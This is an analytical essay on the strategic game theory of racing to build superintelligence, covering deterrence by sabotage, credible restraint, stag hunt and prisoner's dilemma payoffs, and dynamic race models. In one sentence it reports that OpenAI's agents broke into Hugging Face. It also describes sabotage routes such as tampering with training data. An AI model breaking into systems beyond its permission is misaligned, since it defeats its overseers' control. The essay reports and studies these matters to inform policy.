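The paper considers three ways the United States could avoid a serious risk of war, and doubts all of them. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. It might hide the project, but the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would be hard to conceal. Or the rivals might hold off from attacking because they expected to win the race. That would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety, but having that time is one of the main benefits that supporters of racing promise.

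Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so even a state that is very suspicious of the other should hold back.

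But the numbers are illustrative, and another of their examples has the opposite result. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It should build, because 10% is less than 20%, even though it is 80% sure that China would hold back.

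The risk of war could reverse this decision. Suppose that building also carries a 15% chance of setting off a catastrophic war, which the United States considers equally bad, and that the 10% chance of losing control applies if there is no war. The total risk from building is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5%, and the United States should hold back. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether a rival would attack. Katzke and Futerman also worry that success would concentrate power at home, which would strengthen the case for holding back.

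### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that if one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. The rivals could all suffer if the state lost control of its AI, and the state could dominate them if it kept control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. They consider it the default and want to build a strategy around it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers it a possible default, and notes that the threat of sabotage alone might lead states to police themselves.

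Sabotage would probably begin with spying. A rival could then bribe or blackmail an insider to tamper with the training data, or hack the project so that the finished AI performed poorly. If quiet methods failed, it could openly attack the data centres' cooling systems or nearby power plants. Missiles would come near the end, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone would need them. They don't think a state could protect itself by burying its data centres. Construction could take three to five times as long, total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

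The proposal also includes steps to keep sabotage from turning into war. Governments would say in advance which actions they would take and in what order, and would build large data centres far from cities. They would let rivals inspect the data centres, so that nobody attacks one that is only running a chatbot.

Deterrence of this kind would give a state a private reason for restraint. A state that expected its AI to harm only its rivals would now bring harm on itself by building it. Let a be the amount by which building raises the chance of an attack, and L the loss from the attack. Holding back pays when

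s × H × Δp + a × L > G

A rival can attack the project only if it detects the project, believes that it is a threat and decides to act. Suppose the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of an attack is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%. If the attack would cost the developer $500 billion, the developer's expected loss is $60 billion. That would deter most companies, but perhaps not a government that expected to dominate the world if its project succeeded.

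**Detection** is probably the easiest of these steps. Nobody can hide a giant data centre from satellites, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Knowing what happens inside is harder. OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence agency would have much less information. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI would probably give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals could catch up or interfere. But such fast improvement would also give rivals less warning.

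A rival might also see a threat that isn't there. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A private company with no military plans could therefore provoke a foreign government, and a state that secretly held back might get no protection from its restraint.

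Deterrence requires the rival to believe that the project could threaten its survival, and the developer to believe that the rival would attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". Nuclear deterrence began after everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do, but nobody has seen a superintelligence win a war. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

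Quiet sabotage may not convince a developer that the threat of sabotage is real. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that training runs often fail on their own, because this hides the saboteur. But a developer that blames a failure on bad luck will try again, so the sabotage slows it down without deterring it.

**Action** is the most doubtful step, at least if it means open attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. States have been bolder with weaker countries. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Covert hacking is less risky, so it is more likely. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres show that a state will attack such sites during a war, but not that it would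 start a war to do so.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a preventive attack is relatively more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. This weakens the hope that fear of attack will produce restraint. If the leader is more likely to attack, coming second is more dangerous, and G increases.

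Sabotage also has drawbacks if it works. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that it would keep the peace only temporarily, because better chips and algorithms will keep making AI easier to build. Meanwhile, each state may want AI that strongly favours its own side and monitors rivals, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes loss of control so dangerous.

### Could a promise prevent an attack?

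Patell and Guest look for a way to avert preventive war without stopping AI development. They define restraint as a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. The United States could practise restraint while building as fast as it liked, but it would be hard to get its adversaries to believe the promise.

In the model, each side loses c in a preventive war, and the weaker state loses V, which is larger than c, if it is dominated. So a rival should attack only if q × V is greater than c, where q is the probability it assigns to the United States dominating it. With invented values of 30 for c and 100 for V, the rival attacks if q is above 30%. If the attack might fail, q must be even higher.

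The rival may be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use that advantage to dominate anyone. If it puts these chances at 70%, 80% and 70%, the combined chance, q, is about 39% and the rival attacks. If American promises cut the last figure to 35%, q falls to about 20% and the rival waits. So a promise can prevent a war even if the rival still seriously doubts it.

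The United States would find it hard to make even a partly convincing promise, because it would have to keep that promise after becoming far more powerful. Leaders and their aims change. The penalty for breaking the promise would also have to exceed the gain from dominating everyone else, which could be enormous. Spending money just to show good intentions doesn't help, since an aggressive state would spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it finished its AI.

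Patell and Guest's more practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over a first strike. Under their much more ambitious proposals, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It might also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Its adversaries would still have to check that it had no secret weapons or data centres, and Patell and Guest concede that the most ambitious ideas lie far outside current policy.

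A promise not to dominate anyone also addresses only one of the two fears that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The other is that the United States will lose control of its AI. Promises about how Washington intends to use the AI would do little to reassure a rival with that fear. The rival would want evidence that the AI was safe, or would want the project to slow down.

Some strategists would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever adversaries do with AI, without trying to limit the pace of progress. If that worked, a rival would gain less by attacking, and the United States would have less to fear from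 coming second. But it would also weaken deterrence by sabotage, because the United States would have less to fear from an attack on its own project.

The table lists the main uses of AI in this section, who suffers first and how the harm can reach the developer.

| Use of AI | First victims | How harm can return to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A state attacks an adversary with its own AI | The adversary, and civilians near the fighting | The adversary retaliates, the weapons hit their own side, or the tools leak |
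| Foreign spies use a company's AI | The organisations they target | The company loses trust, and its home state may lose secrets |
| A rival steals or copies the AI | The company, which loses some of its lead | The rival uses a copy without safeguards against the company's home state |
| Criminals use AI to steal or extort | Bystanders, mostly businesses and their customers | Some victims are the company's customers, or live in its home state |
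| Terrorists use AI to make a contagious virus | People near the release | The virus spreads to the developer's staff and country |
| A state builds AI that could dominate its rivals | Nobody, until it uses the AI or loses control of it | Rivals sabotage the project or start a war to stop it |

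## When does self-interest favour restraint, whatever rivals do?

A common argument for racing is that restraint achieves nothing while a rival keeps building, because a developer that stops still faces the rival's dangerous AI and also falls behind. This argument is correct for some kinds of harm, but for others, following it would lead a developer to hurt itself for no reason. Small games with invented payoffs are enough to distinguish these cases. They also make it clearer which facts two people would have to disagree about to disagree about racing.

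### Grace's three races

Grace compares three games in her 2022 essay, starting with an ordinary arms race. Each of two players may use up 1 unit of wealth to build weapons, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes everything the other owns, worth 10. A player who builds alone gains 9, and the other loses 10. If both build, neither can take anything and each has wasted 1. Building is the dominant choice, because it yields 9 instead of 0 if the other player doesn't build, and −1 instead of −10 if the other does. Both players would be better off if neither built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

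In the suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, and each builder loses another 1. A player who builds therefore always gets −11. A player who holds back gets 0 if the other also holds back and −10 if the other builds, so holding back is better whatever the other player does.

In the "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50% chance of destroying everyone and a 50% chance of leading to an ordinary arms race. Building alone is worth −1, the average of 9 and −11. If both build, each gets −6, the average of −1 and −11.

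| Payoff to one player | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

With a 50% chance of destruction, the game is a stag hunt. A player should hold back if the other does, since a payoff of 0 is better than −1, and build if the other builds, since −6 is better than −10.

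If p is the chance that building destroys everyone, the same payoffs make building alone worth 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p − 1, or 9 − 20p, which is negative once p passes 45%. Building alongside another builder is worth −1 − 10p, while letting the other player build alone is worth −10 at any p. So holding back when the other player builds is better only if p is above 90%.

Grace stresses that her numbers are made up. The −10 for losing is probably the most questionable, because it makes defeat by a rival as bad as extinction. So once the other player builds, a player who holds back saves only the cost of the weapons.

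Grace also considers a developer that can divide its effort between safety and speed. In one example, its rival puts everything into speed, and most of the assumptions seem to favour doing the same. Misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of killing everyone and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival would also spoil 5% of its successes, and the developer none. Switching from no safety work to full safety work would cut the developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. However, the rival receives half of the benefit of the developer's safety work.

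In Grace's model, the developer should still put everything into safety. A simplified calculation that counts anything short of the best future as worthless gives the same answer. If both race, each wins half the time. The future goes well in 86% of the developer's wins and in 0.86 × 0.95, or about 82%, of the rival's, for an average of 84%. If the developer does only safety work, the rival always wins, but its chance of failure falls from 14% to 7%, so the future goes well 0.93 × 0.95, or about 88%, of the time.

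This result holds only if the rival will use the research and its victory would be nearly as good as the developer's own. In the simplified version, racing beats full safety work if less than about a sixth of the benefit reaches the rival, or if the rival would spoil more than 14% of its successes.

### The same race with three kinds of harm

The disaster in Grace's three races hits everyone. Changing who suffers it can completely change whether self-interest favours restraint. Suppose a developer gets +1 for winning, −1 for coming second and −9 for suffering a catastrophe, and everyone gets 0 if nobody builds. If two developers build, they are equally likely to finish first. Only the first system can fail, with probability p. Holding back means not building at all.

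Take shared harm first. A developer that builds alone gets the prize unless its system fails:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p

Holding back gives 0 if the rival also holds back, so restraint is better when 1 − 10p is negative, meaning p is above 10%.

If only the rival builds, the developer either comes second or suffers the catastrophe:

(1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−9) = −1 − 8p

If both build and the first system works, the developer is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, which averages to zero. So building alongside the rival is worth

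(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−9) = −9p

If a rival builds, building is therefore better than holding back by −9p − (−1 − 8p), or 1 − p. This is positive unless p is 1. Even if the first system had a 99% chance of killing everyone, a self-interested developer should also build if a rival was certain to, because the danger is the same either way. In the rule for when holding back is worthwhile, Δp is zero. The only effect of also building is to raise the developer's chance of winning if everyone survives.

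A large p still makes restraint easier, because it takes less trust. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint gains 10p − 1 if the rival does hold back and costs 1 − p if it doesn't, so it pays on average when

q × (10p − 1) > (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If p is 20%, q must be above 44%. If p is 50%, q only has to be above 11%.

With private harm, a failure costs the developer responsible 9 and costs the other nothing. Assume that nobody wins the race in that case. Building alone is still worth 1 − 10p, so restraint is again the better reply to restraint when p is above 10%. If only the rival builds, the developer loses 1 when the rival succeeds and nothing when it fails:

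(1 − p) × (−1) + p × 0 = −1 + p

If both build, half the time the developer finishes first and expects 1 − 10p, and half the time the rival does and the developer expects −1 + p:

½ × (1 − 10p) + ½ × (−1 + p) = −4.5p

Holding back is better when −1 + p is greater than −4.5p, or when 5.5p is greater than 1. So once p is above about 18%, restraint is best whatever the rival does. (If the second builder took the prize after the first one's failure, the figure would be 20%.)

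*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the AI race to several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get its horse inside first. Nobody knows which horses contain treasure and which contain enemy soldiers. Grace argues that the cities' hurry is no evidence that hurrying is in anyone's interest. If the soldiers would sack only the city that let them in, a neighbour's horse is a poor reason to bring in one's own. The neighbour's horse matters a great deal if the soldiers would go on to attack every other city, because the harm is then shared.

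With external harm, suppose a failure costs the other developer 9 while the one responsible still collects its prize. Building alone is worth 1 at any p. Letting the rival build alone is worth −1 − 8p, as with shared harm. If both build, the developer gets

½ × 1 + ½ × (−1 − 8p) = −4p

Building gains the developer 1 more than holding back if its rival holds back, and 1 + 4p more if its rival builds. The developer is therefore better off building at any value of p. If the rival builds, a greater danger gives the developer more reason to build too, because finishing first is its only protection.

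The table shows the payoffs when p is 20%.

| Who suffers if a system fails | Only this developer builds | Only the rival builds | Both build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −1 | −2.6 | −1.8 | Copy the rival |
| Only the developer responsible | −1 | −0.8 | −0.9 | Hold back |
| Only the other developer | 1 | −2.6 | −0.8 | Build |

When each developer's failures would harm the other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and could both gain from a treaty. If the failures harmed only bystanders, neither developer would have a selfish reason to prevent them, even by treaty. If both built, each would expect ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1), or 0, the same as if neither built, while the bystanders would expect to lose 9p.

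### When joining the race adds to the danger

Self-interest may give a developer reason to hold back even when the danger is shared and a rival is determined to build, because a second builder could increase the danger. Two developers in a close race may both cut corners that one working alone would not. The argument that self-interest gives no reason for restraint in this case assumes that one more builder leaves the danger unchanged.

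Let r be the chance of catastrophe when both build, and p the chance when only the rival builds. Building together is worth −9r. If p is 20%, letting the rival build alone is worth −1 − 8 × 0.20, or −2.6. Holding back is better when 9r is greater than 2.6, so when r is above about 28.9%. If the developer's entry would raise the risk from 20% to 29% or more, it does better by staying out, even though the rival is building.

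In general, self-interest favours restraint when the developer's entry would add more than (1 − p)/9 to the risk, where p is the risk the rival's system already carries. If p is 50%, an extra six percentage points is enough. The more dangerous the rival's system is, the less the developer gains by beating it, because winning only matters if everyone survives.

The losing developer's system could also cause a catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, assumes it can't, because the first superintelligence would defeat or prevent any later one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also assumes that the race ends with the first system, but lists this assumption as a limitation.

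Suppose instead that, if the first system works, the second developer still finishes its own system with probability k, and that it fails independently with the same probability p. Then

r = p + (1 − p) × k × p

The second system adds (1 − p) × k × p to the risk, and holding back pays when that is greater than (1 − p)/9. Dividing both sides by 1 − p leaves

k × p > 1/9

If the second system always arrives, k is 1, and restraint is the dominant choice once p is above about 11%. This differs sharply from a game in which a developer whose rival builds would not hold back even at a 99% risk. If p is 20%, restraint is dominant only when k is above 56%.

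A winner with a decisive military advantage would probably stop its rival from finishing, so k would be small. Without that advantage, the winner might have to let the rival finish, and coming second would be less terrible. Both effects make restraint more attractive. But if the two systems would fail for the same reason, the second system adds little danger once the first has worked, and self-interest again favours copying the rival.

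A state could also reduce the danger by working more slowly. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that "pauses" puts safety first but may still finish before its rival. Its system carries no risk of catastrophe, while a racing state's system carries a 15% risk. If two equally capable states compete for a prize worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and the outcome depends fairly predictably on who is ahead (technological uncertainty of 0.1 in the model, one of the values the paper plots), each has an even chance of winning when both race. If one pauses, its chance of winning falls to about 18%, and the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12.3%.

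Let C be the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth about 0.182 − 0.123C, so pausing is better when C is above roughly 9. The paper's term for this kind of crossing point is a "unilateral break" threshold.

How bad a catastrophe must be to justify pausing depends heavily on whether a state is ahead or behind. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states race. By the paper's formulas, it should pause even if its rival races once a catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. For the laggard, the threshold is about 16 times. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, the leader should pause and the laggard should race, whatever the other does.

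### How likely does a catastrophe have to be?

The threshold of 10% for holding back against a rival that also holds back came from the invented payoffs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a general version. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss from a catastrophe. A developer that builds alone gets W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so holding back is better when

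(1 − p) × W − p × D < 0

p > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), the threshold is a 10% risk, as in the worked example. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. Restraint becomes dominant only when the risk reaches 100%.

The post responded to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence can't work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". He pointed out that a country that suffers a nuclear attack can fire back, but a country that held off on building AI can't suddenly build its own once its rival's has succeeded. Under the formula, the threshold would be 50% only if winning were as good as a catastrophe is bad.

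The formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, because a developer can't lose to a rival that isn't building. Fear of losing therefore can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma and can only increase how much trust each side needs. According to the post, the hard part of an agreement is verifying compliance, because neither side would want to break it if it were sure the other would comply.

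A reader's comment below the post questions the ratio of D to W, because winning might mean using all the resources humanity could ever reach for one's own values, which could be as good as extinction is bad. The commenter doubts that real leaders think on that scale, but says a leader might well hope for AI that cures ageing. For someone who expects to die without it and live almost forever with it, W could be enormous and the threshold uncomfortably high.

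### RAND's version, and who pays the cost

The forum post compares building with a world in which nobody builds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the policy research organisation RAND, models a less drastic kind of restraint. Two countries each choose between keeping a baseline pace and accelerating, which means spending less on reducing risk. In the model, one of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.

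The first country to build AGI gets A, and the other gets B. If they move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first amount from the second shows that accelerating pays when

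(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the extra chance of finishing first, multiplied by the advantage of being first, is greater than c.

Now suppose the rival accelerates. Keeping to the baseline is worth xA + (1 − x)B − c, and accelerating is worth 0.5A + 0.5B − c. Both values include −c, so accelerating is better by (0.5 − x) × (A − B) however large c is. A large c makes cooperation stable if the countries can reach it, but it cannot make one country hold back alone.

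For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2. The left side is 0.3 × 80, or 24. If c is 10, both countries should accelerate whatever the other does. If c is 30, each should copy the other.

Abraham and colleagues include several harms in c, including misuse by people making weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and conflict between great powers. They assume that c is the same for both countries. But different harms may fall on different countries, and changing who bears them can change the game even if the total harm stays the same.

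Suppose c is 30, made up of 12 for misuse, 12 for misalignment and 6 for war. Since 30 is greater than 24, a country should keep to the baseline if its rival does. Now suppose two-thirds of the misuse harm falls on other countries, so the accelerating country bears only 4 of the 12. It then bears 4 + 12 + 6 = 22 in total, which is less than 24, so it should accelerate even if its rival doesn't, although the AI is as dangerous as before. If a country bears a share s of the total harm, c has to be above 24/s for restraint to be in its interest. For a country that bears a quarter, c would have to be above 96.

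Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that one country might be better at pushing the risks of misaligned AGI onto others. Companies can do this too. Bengio and colleagues note that a company has less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

Making part of the cost private works in the opposite direction. Suppose each country that accelerates pays an additional cost u of its own, perhaps because rivals sabotage projects that go too fast. This cost doesn't cancel out when the other country accelerates, since keeping to the baseline avoids it. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does if

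u > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

With the same numbers, a private cost of 25 would achieve what no shared cost could.

Abraham and colleagues mention two other possibilities that could weaken the pressure to race. First, two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. If the loss is c₁ when one country accelerates and c₂ when both do, a country facing an accelerating rival should hold back when c₂ − c₁ is greater than 24. Second, accelerating might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down, reducing the advantage it gains. If accelerating made a country less likely to finish first, it would have no selfish reason to accelerate.

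More options can also make things worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would give the most economic growth, but in the single-round game they sabotage each other.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

A country or company might want to slow down for reasons that such small games leave out. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) starts from the fact that safety work takes time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks opponents of restraint often avoid the obvious difficulty that, if humanity will survive only by slowing down, anyone who rules out slowing down has no plan for survival.

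Carlsmith accepts that delay has drawbacks. About 0.75% of people die each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Delay also leaves humanity exposed to other threats, such as engineered pandemics, for which he assumes a 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve for at least the first few years. This calculation applies when everybody slows down together, and it counts the losses to all of humanity, which may be larger than the decision-maker's own.

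A single developer has two main ways to slow down. It can "burn a lead" by spending its head start on safety work. A company nine months ahead can do this for nine months and lose little except the lead, but that may not be long enough, and the companies behind it may be less careful with their time. The developer can also drop out of the race. It could then put more resources into safety research that others might use, as in Grace's example, though the remaining racers would still endanger it.

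Carlsmith illustrates the choice with two countries. If the first country builds superintelligence and its rival doesn't, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance that the first country leads the new world order. If the rival builds first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and the rival leads if people survive. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is only 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the two.

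The first country has a strong reason to rush if its rival is rushing, because finishing first lowers the risk of extinction and gives it a better outcome if people survive. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which may not be worth it. Carlsmith therefore thinks the situation could easily be a stag hunt. He adds that holding back could be the only rational choice for both countries if a second country rushing added enough to the danger created by the first, for instance because their alignment efforts might fail independently.

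In a stag hunt, pessimism about a rival can be self-fulfilling. If a government announces that China will never slow down and races for that reason, it gives China a good reason to keep racing.

### How bad is it if the rival wins?

Supporters of racing often reply that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that the free world's "very survival will be at stake". The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

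In the worked example, the payoff was −1 for coming second and −9 for a catastrophe. Suppose the payoff for coming second is −8 instead, and p is still 20%. If the harm is shared and only the rival builds, the developer's expected payoff is 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × (−9), or −8.2. If both build, it is 0.8 × (½ × 1 + ½ × (−8)) + 0.2 × (−9), or −4.6. Holding back alone now leaves the developer 3.6 worse off than building too, up from 0.8.

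The game is still a stag hunt, as the forum post's formula implies, but the conditions for restraint are much stricter. The developer now needs to be 78% sure that its rival will hold back, up from 44%. If the rival is determined to build, the developer should stay out only if its own entry would raise the shared risk from 20% to more than 85%, up from 29%. Even with private harm, restraint is dominant only when p is above 50%, up from 18%.

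Carlsmith's example is more sensitive to this fear. Let extinction be worth 0, the country's own order 1 and the rival's order v. Suppose that if neither rushes, people survive in 90% of cases, and the country then gets the average of 1 and v. Holding back together is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, while rushing alone is worth 0.5. If the rival's order is half as good as the country's own, holding back is worth 0.675, clearly more than rushing. But if the rival's order is no better than extinction, holding back is worth only 0.45, and the country should rush even if its rival doesn't. The two choices are equally good when v is about 0.11, and above that holding back is better.

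Fear of losing can create a prisoner's dilemma in Carlsmith's example because a slower, safer race still has a winner, so a country that holds back may end up living under its rival. RAND's condition includes the gap between A and B for the same reason. The forum post avoids this dilemma because restraint there means that nobody builds, and so nobody wins. A permanent ban would therefore reduce the fear of losing more than a slowdown would, provided that both sides trusted the ban to last.

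How bad a rival's victory would be depends partly on whose interests count. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a forum post about a future run by the Chinese Communist Party, expects that it might give most beings reasonable welfare but miss much greater benefits from continued moral progress. That loss could be astronomical to someone who cares about the whole future of civilisation, but for a government concerned with whether its citizens will be alive and reasonably well off in thirty years, such a future is far better than extinction. In an imagined conversation in her 2022 essay, Grace suggests that any humans with vast intelligence at their disposal might create a similarly good future. Her opponent replies that the winners might foolishly make their current values permanent before thinking them through.

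*Against racing to AGI* argues that the winner would not necessarily be able to dominate anyone. It adds that fear of a dominant rival supports cooperation and deterrence as much as racing, since those could also prevent the rival from dominating. Carlsmith takes the fear more seriously. He worries that restraint could help authoritarian states gain lasting power, and thinks some supporters of slowing down have been reluctant to admit this trade-off.

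The fear of a rival winning should matter less as the danger of losing control increases, because a rival can't rule the world with AI it doesn't control. In the example where coming second means a loss of 8, raising p, the chance of losing control, from 20% to 90% cuts the penalty for holding back alone from 3.6 to 0.45. Holding back is then in the developer's interest if there is more than about a 5% chance that its rival will hold back too.

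But the rival acts on its own estimate of p. Carlsmith points out that a country that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever anyone else does, and may not even want an agreement to slow down. A developer that puts the risk at 20% could face a rival that puts it at 2%. With the original payoffs, the rival expects to gain 0.8 by building alone, so it would build even if it were sure that the developer wouldn't. Trust then doesn't affect the developer's decision, which depends on how much its own entry would add to the danger. If it would add less than about nine percentage points, self-interest favours joining the race.

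## Does a shared danger slow a race already under way?

In the games so far, each developer chooses once. A real race lasts years, and a company that slows down in March can speed up again in June if its rivals haven't followed. Three models from 2026 cover races in progress, and their results differ on whether a shared danger would slow anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that a large enough danger rules out permanent racing. In Gan's model, companies respond to the danger, but much less than they would under a rule that bound them all.

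The models' results differ mostly because of their assumptions about whether a pause makes anyone safer, how rivals respond to it, and how much a developer loses by coming second.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

In Tan's model, the leader deploys AGI first and the other developer becomes the follower. Let V be the value of the AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe, and I the cost of deploying. If all goes well, the follower gets a share S of the value. The two expected payoffs are

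Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

A developer prefers to lead when the first amount is larger. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is in both, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. If the winner takes everything, S is zero and the condition for deploying is just

π × V > I

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AGI is worth 10, has an 80% chance of being safe and costs 1 to deploy, and that each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Leading is worth 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, and following is worth −20, so the developer deploys even though it expects a loss. If each side would instead lose 1,000, leading is worth −193 and following −200, so leading is still better by 7.

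A developer with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain. If the possible loss were 100, the AGI would have to be worth more than 26.25, and if it were 1,000, more than 251.25. In the race, the AGI only has to be worth more than 1.25 in either case. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", and a larger catastrophe widens it. He therefore doubts that a smaller disaster would frighten developers into slowing down, since it would mainly raise their estimates of D. It might also lower their estimates of π, but even if π fell to 40%, the AGI would only have to be worth more than 2.5.

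Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a first strike usually survives, so waiting is worth about zero and the harm from nuclear war still counts against striking. But waiting could be worth zero in the AI race too, if the rival also waited. The RAND model included this possibility, but Tan leaves it out because he assumes that the rival is already racing.

Even against a rival that never waits, the catastrophe cancels out only if both developers' systems are equally dangerous. If the developer's own AGI is safe with probability π₁ and the rival's with probability π₂, leading is better (in a winner-takes-all race) when

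π₁ × V − I + (π₁ − π₂) × D > 0

Tan applies this formula to developers who think they are more careful than their rivals. If a developer puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 75%, the last term adds 5. It would then deploy even an AGI worth nothing to it, just to stop the rival from going first. The more it fears a catastrophe, the harder it races. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

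The formula can also favor waiting. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer the longer developers work on safety, but his comparison gives leader and follower the same amount of time. Suppose instead that when one developer waits, the other feels less hurried and spends a few more months on safety, raising π₂ to 88%. Following is then worth −12, which is better than −13. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000, an improvement of just over 0.7 percentage points would be enough to make following better. So the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal once waiting has any effect on the danger.

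### When one developer's pause makes everyone safer

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety, which stands for work such as alignment research and institutional preparation, advances on its own at a fixed rate slower than the companies' full speed. Nothing can go wrong while the more capable company's AI stays within what safety can handle. Once it gets ahead of safety, both companies face some chance of a disaster that would end all their profits, and that chance may grow as the AI gets further ahead.

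Suppose working at full speed raises a company's profits by 10% a month, its rival's full-speed work lowers them by 6%, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by 4% a month. If both slow down to match safety, their profits grow by 2% a month and they face no danger. For simplicity, the example assumes the danger is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety. The numbers are invented, but the thresholds follow from the paper's formulas.

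If the danger is below 2% a month, the extra growth is worth the risk, and the companies can't sustain a permanent slowdown. Between 2% and 5%, they may end up racing or keeping pace with safety. Above 5%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

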